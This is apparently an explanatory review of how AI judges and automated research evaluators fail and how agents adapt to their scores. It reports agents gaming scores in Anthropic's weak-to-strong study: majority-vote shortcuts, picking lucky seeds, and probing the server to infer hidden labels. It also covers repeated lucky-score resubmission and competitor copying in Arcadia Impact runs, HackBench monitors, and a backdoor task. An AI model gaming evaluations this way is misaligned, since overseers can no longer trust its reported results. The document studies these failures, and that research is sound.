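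Suppose two weak models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then 8.8% of false claims will get past both models. If two stronger models each accept only 5% but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% will get past both. The stronger pair accepts far fewer false claims, but its second model misses 53% of the first one's errors, compared with 44% for the weak pair, so cross-checking catches a smaller share of them.

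Choosing models from different developers does not reliably reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families using linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors on MNLI all came from different families.

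Shared mistakes also affect how a model grades others. A judge that gets a question wrong will tend to mark the same wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models that made mistakes like their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. A lab that avoids having a model judge its own answers may therefore still get a judge that favours that model, if the two make similar mistakes.

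### Consistency within a single judge

Contradictions can prove that a judge is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", it must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues extend this to two models. If each model accepts both statements, they share an error, and a program can count such cases without an answer key.

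The count of contradictions gives a minimum for shared errors, and the true number can be far higher. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those pairs, they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals an error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, which looks the same as agreeing on the right answer. On three text benchmarks, with thresholds adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on was false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. Training a judge to avoid contradictions can therefore remove the evidence of an error without correcting it.

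Some researchers use consistency to find the answers themselves. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from earlier work by Collin Burns and colleagues, looks inside a model for a pattern that behaves like truth. It presents each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and learns to turn the model's internal activity into scores *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

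The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second term is small when at least one score is close to zero, which prevents the method from giving 0.5 to everything. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01.

The formula contains nothing about truth. A pattern that tracks whether an answer sounds liberal could also give a high score to a claim and a low one to its denial. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this method and others on two Llama 3.1 models. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from an easy task with known answers. The researchers, from Anthropic, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the research programme MATS, tried three kinds of difficulty:

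- **Conspicuous features unrelated to truth.** They added features such as flattery of the user, unusual punctuation or a change of tense to solutions of maths problems, with no connection to whether the solutions were correct. Accuracy fell for the most conspicuous features. On political claims, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead of whether the claim was true, although the prompt clearly asked about truth.
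- **Very few bad examples.** When the task was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands, methods without labels did poorly even if half of the training examples were malicious. They often did worse when 1% or none were.
- **Questions without a factual answer.** The methods were often as confident about political values as about maths. One of them, in which a model repeatedly labels examples for itself, ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

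Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy examples, sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three difficulties. The models were small by current standards, and some of the mixtures were artificial. Still, a lab choosing among research results could face all three difficulties at once, because fluent writing is conspicuous, serious fraud may be rare, and the importance of a result is partly a matter of values. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

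### Paying judges to predict one another

Peer prediction addresses a different problem: how to get judges to report honestly when nobody can check their reports. The method, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays each judge according to how well their report predicts another judge's.

Suppose half of the lab's methods are sound, and each judge's private impression of a method is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If one judge thinks a method is sound, the chance that another thinks so too is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If the first judge thinks it is flawed, the chance is 32%. The payment scheme turns a report of "sound" into a forecast of 68% and a report of "flawed" into a forecast of 32%. It then pays

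1 − (outcome − forecast)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the other judge reports "sound" and 0 otherwise. A judge who thinks the method is sound expects 0.78 for saying so and 0.65 for lying, provided that the other judge is honest.

The scheme assumes that its designer knows these probabilities and that the judges care about the payment, which for a language model could be a reward during training. It also assumes that the judges do not settle on a way of answering other than honest reporting. If both always report "sound", each earns 0.90, which is more than they would earn by reporting honestly.

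Later versions address this by rewarding agreement on the same method and subtracting agreement on different methods. Judges who always say "sound" then score zero, because they agree equally often on both. Honest judges score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. But suppose half of the write-ups sound confident, and each judge can tell which ones with 95% accuracy. Judges who report "sound" whenever a write-up seems confident to them will agree on 90.5% of methods and score about 0.4, more than twice as much as honest judges. The scheme can only reward what the judges have in common, and they may agree more easily on a superficial feature than on the truth.

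Honest judges can still share a mistake. If every judge sincerely but wrongly believes that a bold method is better, peer prediction will reward them for saying so. Such agreement would have misled a lab in Yang and Shi's experiment with tuned hypotheses, where judges from two developers both rated the tuned claims as more novel, although far fewer of them were true.

### When AI rarely says no

Language models may also share a bias against rejecting ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-written hypotheses. For each paper, they extracted the scientific puzzle and its background and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing those in the paper. Each scientist received five hypotheses about the puzzle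 in their own paper. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

The models rarely proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Scientists did so in only 0.8% of papers, and each model did it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed such a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this tendency from a literature in which scientists often leave negative results unpublished. If so, adding models trained on the same literature would not supply the missing hypotheses.

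When language models acted as judges, they put most hypotheses in the upper middle of the scale, whereas experts rated weak ones harshly. None of the three models tested had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts on any quality. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference. They also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the researchers' own (7.30 versus 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1, and 6.67 versus 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). A panel of such judges could agree that nearly every hypothesis was good enough to keep.

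A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the scientists' preferences predicted those preferences up to 27% better than leading judge models did. The model may also have learned the scientists' biases, since they were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work. The survey measured opinions, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true.

The study also presents a stylized model of science, in which a mix of human and AI work does best because AI errors are correlated and null results are suppressed. The survey supports the assumption that AI proposes few null hypotheses. It does not establish how strongly AI errors about the truth are correlated or how much science loses as a result, so the model's best mix follows from its assumptions, not from measurement. Hypotheses from reasoning models were also as varied as those from human authors, which may weaken the case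 for assuming correlated errors.

The formula for correlated judges shows why combining human and AI judges could help with selection. If the errors of ten AI judges have a correlation of 0.6, their average score has an error variance of 0.64σ², and unlimited further judges of the same kind would reduce it only to 0.60σ². Adding one person instead, with an error variance of 2σ² but errors independent of the panel's, reduces it to 0.48σ² if the lab gives the person's score a weight of 24%. The person helps despite being much less accurate than the panel because they make different mistakes. If the person's errors had a correlation of 0.57 with the panel's average error, adding their score would no longer help. The survey can't be used to tell which case is closer to reality, because it compared AI ratings with human ratings but didn't compare either with the truth.

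## What happens when researchers and AI agents adapt to the evaluator?

If AI agents see an evaluator's scores and use them to produce new methods, whatever the evaluator overrates becomes more common. When a lab only uses the scores to choose among finished methods, the evaluator may still overrate some and the lab may pick a bad one, but the methods themselves don't change.

In the earlier example of a flaw that raises the score, 10% of the candidates had the flaw, but 56% of the top 1% did. If agents model their next batch on that top 1%, so that 56% of the new batch has the flaw, about 96% of the new top 1% will have it. The flawed share still grows under gentler selection, but more slowly. If the lab keeps the better-scoring half each time, the share reaches 59% by the fourth round and 78% by the fifth.

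Researchers and AI agents can adapt to a flaw in the evaluator even if nobody knows that the flaw exists. Agents that work out what the evaluator rewards can adapt faster. Yang and Shi's strategy tuned to an LLM judge lost roughly half or more of its precision after only three rounds of rewriting.

### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with a loop of this kind. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

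The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, learning from the teacher's unreliable labels. A student that simply copies the teacher will also copy its mistakes. A good method gets the student to use what it already knows. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

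PGR = (*A* − *W*)/(*S* − *W*),

where *A* is the student's accuracy with the method, *W* is the teacher's accuracy, and *S* is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets it to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it has lost nothing by having a weak one.

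Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions to a remote server as often as they liked, and the server returned their PGR. The workspaces did not contain the correct labels.

After 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best of those reached 0.23. The comparison favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents also had about seven times as many working hours, if the two researchers worked eight hours a day. Some of the 0.97 may be luck, since it is the highest of many scores on a test that the agents received feedback from, but the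 gap is so large that luck probably doesn't explain most of it. One of the agents' other methods, which reached 0.93, used Contrast-Consistent Search, the method from the previous section, to help decide which of the teacher's labels to trust.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested the two best methods on two new tasks, judging maths solutions and judging computer code. They allowed changes to a method's settings but not to the method itself. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on what the student could do without training, and the student was much weaker at code.

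The researchers also tested another top method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way to elicit its preferences. One failed trial is weak evidence that the agents' ideas do not scale up, but the study has no example of one that did.

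### How the agents exploited the scoring

The researchers ran the search on the chat task because the agents had found ways to do well on maths and code without supervising anything. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped the programs by which language model seemed to have written them and learned which groups were more often correct. These shortcuts produce accurate predictions and therefore a high PGR, but they are useless for supervising a strong model on questions where no such shortcut exists.

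Other exploits depended on repeated feedback. An agent could train the same method many times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random parts of training, and keep the luckiest result. In an extreme case, an agent used that lucky model to train the next one and repeated the process. A lucky seed may produce a better model, but it doesn't improve the method, so another lab that uses the method can't expect the same gain. Agents also inferred some of the hidden labels by making small changes to their predictions and watching how the score changed.

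None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they fixed the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries. The 0.97 therefore excludes the exploits that people noticed but could include ones they missed.

A common way to catch shortcuts is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ from the training data. A model that has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them will fail on photographs of cows on a beach. Such a test can only expose a shortcut that stops working on the new data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues included tests with maths problems from a different source and harder programming questions. But the most common answer also tended to be right on the new maths problems, and running a program reveals whether it works however hard the question is. Changing the source or difficulty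 of the questions didn't remove these shortcuts because the agents were exploiting how the answers had been produced and labelled.

Capping the number of submissions also helped little. It suppressed the exploits only at very strict limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same exploits appeared. One reason is that the error in the best score grows slowly with the number of submissions. If all submissions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of 1,000 will score about 3.2 standard errors too high and the best of 100 about 2.5. Cutting submissions by 90% therefore reduces this error by less than a quarter. Agents can also exploit shortcuts in the data with hardly any submissions, because they can find them in their own workspaces.

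Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. In its August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, Anthropic held some benchmarks out of the search.

### Repeating the measurement and reading the record

Some false progress disappears when someone measures it again. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time. Six models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026, and all appeared to make progress. When METR reran each solution more than 40 times, the gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

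Some dubious gains survived repeated runs. They came from changes that fitted the contest's exact target too closely, for example by stopping training as soon as the model reached the required level, or by freezing part of the network just before then. These changes save time on every run but are of little use to anyone training a different model. Distinguishing them from sound improvements took someone who knew the contest's purpose. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two newest models' ideas were good enough to adopt, and that those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's confirmed gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

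A lab could ask another model to look for such behaviour in the trace logs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 research runs that contain reward hacking. Agents had produced 41 of the hacks on their own, and the researchers had a model insert the other 128 into honest runs. A typical run contained over a million characters of text and 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack. The researchers asked eight models to flag the hacking commands, and scored them on a combination of precision (the share of flagged commands that were part of a hack) and recall (the share of hacking commands that were flagged). The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100, and six of the eight scored below 53.

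Every run in the set contained a hack, so the test doesn't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. The test may also be stricter than a lab needs, because a monitor that flags the wrong command in a dishonest run has still found a run worth checking.

Li, Jin and colleagues inserted hacks partly because real ones were hard to collect. In their preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly forbade it. A clear prohibition may therefore be a simple and useful precaution, but it can only cover hacks its author has thought of. The agents in the weak-to-strong study found exploits that nobody had anticipated.

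### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Researchers can misread a run even when they have the full record. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three automated research projects by the organisation's alignment team. In each, four to six Claude agents worked on a task, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred findings. A hidden evaluation scored each finding, and a leaderboard showed the agents how they compared.

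To make sense of so much material, the team used check-ins, in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without competition. Another model then rated from 0 to 100 how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted.

**Learning made-up concepts.** The agents had to teach a model bundles of features, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The check-ins showed some less valuable work that the researcher had missed, though none of it ruined the run. One agent abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another ignored the practice test and tuned its work directly to the hidden one. A third submitted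 more than ten nearly identical versions in a row, because the leaderboard counted only an agent's best score. It said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

**Building a lasting backdoor.** A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The agents had to install one that would survive further training. Their methods reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so the score no longer distinguished between them. The agents then designed harder tests for themselves, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make the backdoor last. Arcadia Impact considers this by far its most successful run and thinks the agents could pursue the task's purpose because they could no longer raise their score. A second run went similarly. Checking the work was still difficult because the agents' descriptions of it became increasingly hard to understand.

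In one task, agents had to write a persuasive blog post and collect evidence for its claim that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers who use it. LLM judges scored the drafts. The agents soon found that the judges were inconsistent, giving the same text 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. After that, they mostly resubmitted the same post, hoping for a lucky score, and after about 150 submissions the text had barely changed. The team asked for new ideas, changed the scoring weights and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The same happened in a second run with a different model and no interventions.

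The researcher was also wrong to dismiss that second run entirely, since the check-ins showed periods of real research in it. One agent restarted with a fresh memory and began to collect data from an online forum for alignment research instead of resubmitting rivals' posts. After it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to chasing the score.

Arcadia Impact suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run ask their AI tools to search the logs for what they expect to find. In the first project this hid bad work, and in the third it hid good work. An audit with a fixed list of questions might be less vulnerable to this than a general request to see how the run went.

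Three projects cannot show how common these problems are. The team did not repeat the backdoor task with a harder score, so it is uncertain whether the lack of a useful score caused the success. In the third task, the agents were told what to conclude, which Arcadia Impact thinks may have encouraged them to game it. Check-ins rely on the agent's own account, and asking an agent about competition may prompt it to mention competition. The repeated submissions are firmer evidence because anyone can compare the texts.

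### When the evaluator changes too

A lab can revise its evaluator as the agents adapt. Li, Jin and colleagues did this with a model that wrote missing sections of computer science papers. They found that LLM judges preferred AI-written sections to the published originals in 64% to 85% of comparisons. Training the model on these judges' preferences would have moved it further from expert writing. They therefore had a language model rewrite the grading criteria until the originals scored higher, and trained the writing model on those criteria. They then looked for new criteria on which the writing model still fell short, and repeated the process.

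On a scale where the original section scores 10, the writing model's score on the first set of criteria rose from 8.1 to 11.3. On a third set, which was not used in training, its score rose only from 8.4 to 9.6. A lower score was expected there because the third set targeted the model's remaining weaknesses. But a lab with only the first set would have concluded that the model wrote better than the experts.

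Some of the improvement was real. The researchers compared sections for their own papers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18. But the method depends on expert work that is better than the model's, and there will be none left to use once agents do research that experts cannot match or cannot judge.

### Selection without cheating

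Methods can also adapt to an evaluator when everyone is honest. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a hundred laboratories that never cheat but differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false results. New laboratories are more likely to copy the methods of those that publish more, much as an AI lab might copy its highest-scoring agent.

In the model, a laboratory detects a real effect with probability *W*, which Smaldino and McElreath call its power. If its effort is *e*, on a scale from 1 to 100, it reports an effect that does not exist with probability

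*W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

More effort means fewer false positives but also slower work. A laboratory starts a new study at any given step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. Only positive results about new hypotheses are publishable, and one new hypothesis in ten is true. With *W* = 0.8, this gives the following results for laboratories that test only new hypotheses:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 1,000 steps | Share of papers that are false |
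|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 78 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 199 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 680 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one, so its methods spread. In the simulations, effort fell and false results came to dominate, although no laboratory decided to lower its standards.

Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory lost 100 times as much from a failed replication as it had gained from the original paper. Some careless laboratories always escaped checking, and those had the most papers.

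Other researchers independently rebuilt the model for *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023). In a correction published the same year, Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged a coding error that affected the simulation in which laboratories' replication rates could evolve, and reported that their conclusions still held after they fixed it. But the decline is not inevitable. A 2019 extension of the model, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, considers changes such as publishing negative results, which would remove much of the advantage of a high false-positive rate.

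### A game between authors and reviewers

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories change while the rules for publication stay the same. The model by Liu and colleagues, published in November 2026, lets reviewers adapt as well. In this model, authors can do exploratory research, which may or may not earn recognition, or acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers reward. Reviewers can check a paper carefully or judge it superficially, by signs of merit that are quick to check, such as its presentation or an automated score.

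Let *x* be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research and *y* the share of reviews that are superficial. Two equations describe what each side gains by taking the less demanding option:

- author's gain from acceptance-oriented research = α + β*y*
- reviewer's gain from superficial reviewing = γ + κ*x*

α is an author's gain from acceptance-oriented rather than exploratory research when all reviews are careful, combining the resources saved with the change in the chance of acceptance. β measures how much this gain grows as superficial reviewing spreads. γ is a reviewer's gain from superficial reviewing when all authors do exploratory research, calculated as the time saved minus the value the reviewer places on being accurate. κ measures how much more tempting superficial reviewing becomes when acceptance-oriented authors submit more papers, or papers that take longer to check.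 In each group, the option that gives the larger gain becomes more common.

Liu and colleagues work through an example with illustrative numbers, not estimated from any real conference. Acceptance adds 1 to an author's payoff. Producing an acceptance-oriented paper subtracts 0.1, and producing an exploratory one subtracts 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and superficial reviewers swap these rates. Then α = (0.2 − 0.1) + (0.45 − 0.65) = −0.1. Switching from careful to superficial reviews changes the difference in acceptance rates from −0.2 to +0.2, so β = 0.4. For reviewers, γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.4.

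Acceptance-oriented research therefore pays once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, and superficial reviewing pays once more than half of authors are acceptance-oriented. What happens next depends on where the community starts:

| Acceptance-oriented authors | Superficial reviews | Author's gain | Reviewer's gain | What happens first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.06 | −0.16 | Both shares fall |
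| 80% | 80% | +0.22 | +0.12 | Both shares rise |
| 30% | 40% | +0.06 | −0.08 | Authors get worse, reviewers get better |

The community ends up with exploratory research and careful reviews from the first starting point, and with acceptance-oriented research and superficial reviews from the second. Both outcomes are stable because a single author or reviewer who changes strategy does worse. An author who tries exploratory research among superficial reviewers will probably face rejection, and a reviewer who checks carefully among acceptance-oriented authors has too much to check. The outcome from the third starting point depends on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster.

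Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both the careful and the superficial outcome, so publication figures would not show which one a community had reached. If an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the superficial one. That loss depends on the assumed values. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2, everyone would behave the same way, but the superficial outcome would be better, at 0.78 per submission.

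The same feedback could arise inside a lab. Researchers who supervise more agents have less time to check each result, so they may favour agents whose results look good at a glance. If the lab copies those agents, it will have more results of that kind to check.

In the example, an institution can break the cycle by paying for careful reviews of more than 75% of submissions, or by giving reviewers a reward of more than 0.2 for each careful review. Smaller measures may have no effect once the superficial outcome is established. A temporary reward can have a lasting effect if it continues until careful reviewing is worthwhile without it. When both sides started at 80%, a reward of 0.3 had to last 43 units of model time, which do not correspond to any real period.

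When papers can be produced quickly, even careful reviewing can fail to favor exploratory research. Suppose acceptance-oriented authors can write two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one. Even if every review is careful, they gain 2 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.70, compared with 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 for exploratory work. Auditing every submission would not make them switch, because careful reviewers still accept 45% of their papers. Exploratory authors would gain more only if careful reviewers accepted fewer than 32.5% of the quickly produced papers, and that threshold falls as production gets faster.

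## How can an evaluator be tested, and which selection procedures limit its errors?

An evaluator's record of picking good methods, which labs tend to treat as a reason to trust it, proves nothing if the only evidence that the methods were good is the evaluator's own score. The sociologist Harry Collins called this kind of circularity the experimenter's regress. His main example was the search for gravitational waves, which the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected around 1970. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They couldn't tell which detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector.

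Collins also studied physicists building a new kind of laser. They avoided the regress because anyone could see whether the laser vaporised concrete. AlphaEvolve's scoring function gives a lab that kind of check on some tasks. An LLM judge's score for importance is more like a reading from Weber's detector, which had no such check.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin objected that experimenters can calibrate a detector by feeding it pulses of known energy. Collins replied that they must then assume the pulses are similar enough to real waves. Testing a reviewer with errors planted in papers requires a similar assumption, since a reviewer that finds 71 of 100 planted errors may do much better or worse on the errors that research agents really make. Other tests of evaluators also need cases where someone has an answer, and those may differ from the cases the lab cares about.

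### Questions that only experts can answer

A lab can test an evaluator on questions that experts can answer but the evaluator's users cannot. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between the users' and the experts'. For example, lab staff who know no surgery could use an LLM judge to choose among answers to surgical questions, and surgeons could then grade the choices. If the staff choose almost as well as surgeons would, the lab has some reason to trust the same arrangement where it has no experts to ask.

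A correct verdict can still rest on a wrong reason. An evaluator might reject a method because the write-up is clumsy, when the real fault is that the model was trained on the test questions. That evaluator would accept the same fault in a well-written paper. To test for this problem, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions in which experts have marked where or why the reasoning fails. The questions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. A judge must decide whether each solution is correct and, if not, identify the error. One set of programming items consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify what is wrong with it.

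Even expert answers need checking, since the annotators marked only 222 of the 319 medical items as unambiguous and ready to use. Recchia and colleagues also had a Claude model decide whether a judge's description of an error matched the expert's, so part of the score depends on another LLM judge.

These tests cannot reveal mistakes that the experts share, such as the nineteenth-century belief in the aether.

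### Proposals on which researchers agree

Many research choices have no known correct answer, only expert opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, chosen partly by how confident the researchers said they were. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark about which proposal is better in 77% of pairs, while Claude Fable 5 agreed in 60%.

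If the pairs are independent, random guessing would reach 60% about 4% of the time, so Fable 5 probably did a little better than chance. The result is weaker evidence about the choices on which a lab most needs help, because the benchmark leaves out many of the pairs that divided the researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* also doubted that the raters had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If they didn't, a model could lose points for making a better-informed choice than theirs.

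Evaluators of proposals also need a fair human comparison. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone spends money on them. It contains 1,099 real research proposals with labels derived from reviewers' assessments. For 327 of them, experts also judged the proposal alone. These judgements help to separate a model's poor judgement from a lack of information, since nobody reading only the proposal can see a flaw that appears only in the finished work.

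### Research that finished after the training data ended

Predictions by experts and models can be tested against recent research that neither had seen. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggests an example from image recognition. DiffPure is a defence that cleans images of changes made to fool a classifier. The tester would take a model whose training ended just after DiffPure appeared and ask it how best to attack that defence. An evaluator would then compare proposals from several models, or from people who did not know the outcome, with DiffAttack, a later method that defeated DiffPure.

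It can be hard to establish that a model had not seen the answer. Another commenter, on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?*, noticed that the post listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, although Anthropic had released the model in October. The check may have counted good guesses as memories. A check that makes this mistake could remove the papers a model predicted well and make the model's judgement look worse than it is.

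A test overstates a model's accuracy on new papers if some of the test papers were in its training data. Suppose the model predicts outcomes correctly for 60% of new papers and 95% of papers it was trained on. If a fifth of the test papers were in its training data, it will score 67%. Testers can reduce this risk by using only papers that appeared after the model's release and by cutting off its access to the web.

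A clean test still covers only the work that people chose to do and publish. A better attack on DiffPure that nobody tried would be marked wrong because it doesn't match DiffAttack. The tester could run that attack to see whether it is better, but would then be doing new research instead of reusing old results.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues avoid published answers through a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent works on the same question as researchers whose paper on it is unpublished, and those researchers then grade the agent's work. The two six-day, $3,000 projects described earlier were about the personas that language models adopt and about detecting changes in tabular data that could make a model unreliable. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had separate computing for experiments.

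The two authors gave overall scores of 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") out of 6, and both were confident in their verdicts. They liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they objected to the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing.

These reviews closely matched the AI reviews that the agents received while they worked, which is the most useful result for the lab. One author complained that the personality traits in the first paper looked hand-picked, and the agent's last AI review had called them the "friendliest possible case". The other author thought it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no such signal could work. An AI review had also objected that failures with six hand-designed statistics did not establish this.

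The AI reviews were worse at showing which objections mattered. They put problems that the experts considered fatal in long lists with minor ones. The agents treated all of these problems as roughly equal and did not fix the main ones. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues caution that this does not show the AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A better test would mix the agents' papers with good papers on the same questions, such as the authors' own, and check whether the AI reviewers rank them correctly.

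The scores may be too low because the grading was not blind and the authors had their own approach to each question. Hiding who wrote each paper would have been difficult anyway, since both agents wrote in a dense style that the experts found hard to follow. However, much of the authors' criticism concerns things others can check, such as the use of small or artificial datasets. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and most of the other records, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the question that was still unpublished.

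The researchers' own expectations could also have influenced the study. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. Twelve collaborators recorded predictions before seeing any results, and the agents did better than some of them predicted. Nine of the eleven who answered expected engineering errors that the agents could not resolve, but the agents resolved all but one of the technical problems. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking.

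Two papers are weak evidence of how often such agents would succeed. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that had been the true rate, and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would have failed 49% of the time (0.7²). Even a success rate of 75% would produce two failures about 6% of the time. The evidence for a lower rate is how far both papers fell short, and a third run in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked on one of the same questions and made many of the same mistakes. All of these models are older than the current best ones.

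### Tasks that METR's staff scored themselves

METR faces the same problem when it measures how well models can do AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A program can score many coding tasks, but METR used human judgement for other tasks. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs.

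Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff did not consider any of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These can both be true if METR's bar is lower than practical usefulness. The change in rating shows progress, but a scale with so few steps cannot show how fast models are improving. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

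The design task resembles a shadow evaluation because the people who grade the work would also use it. They know what they need, but they may undervalue a design that departs from their usual methods.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) used a similar dataset of conceptual arguments, rated by people, for one of the five tasks in its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5. Human ratings make such a task easy to score, but a model that understood an argument better than the raters would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

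Watching a model work can reveal problems that are not clear from its final grade. On an open-ended research task, METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. An agent with this weakness may correctly answer an unimportant question.

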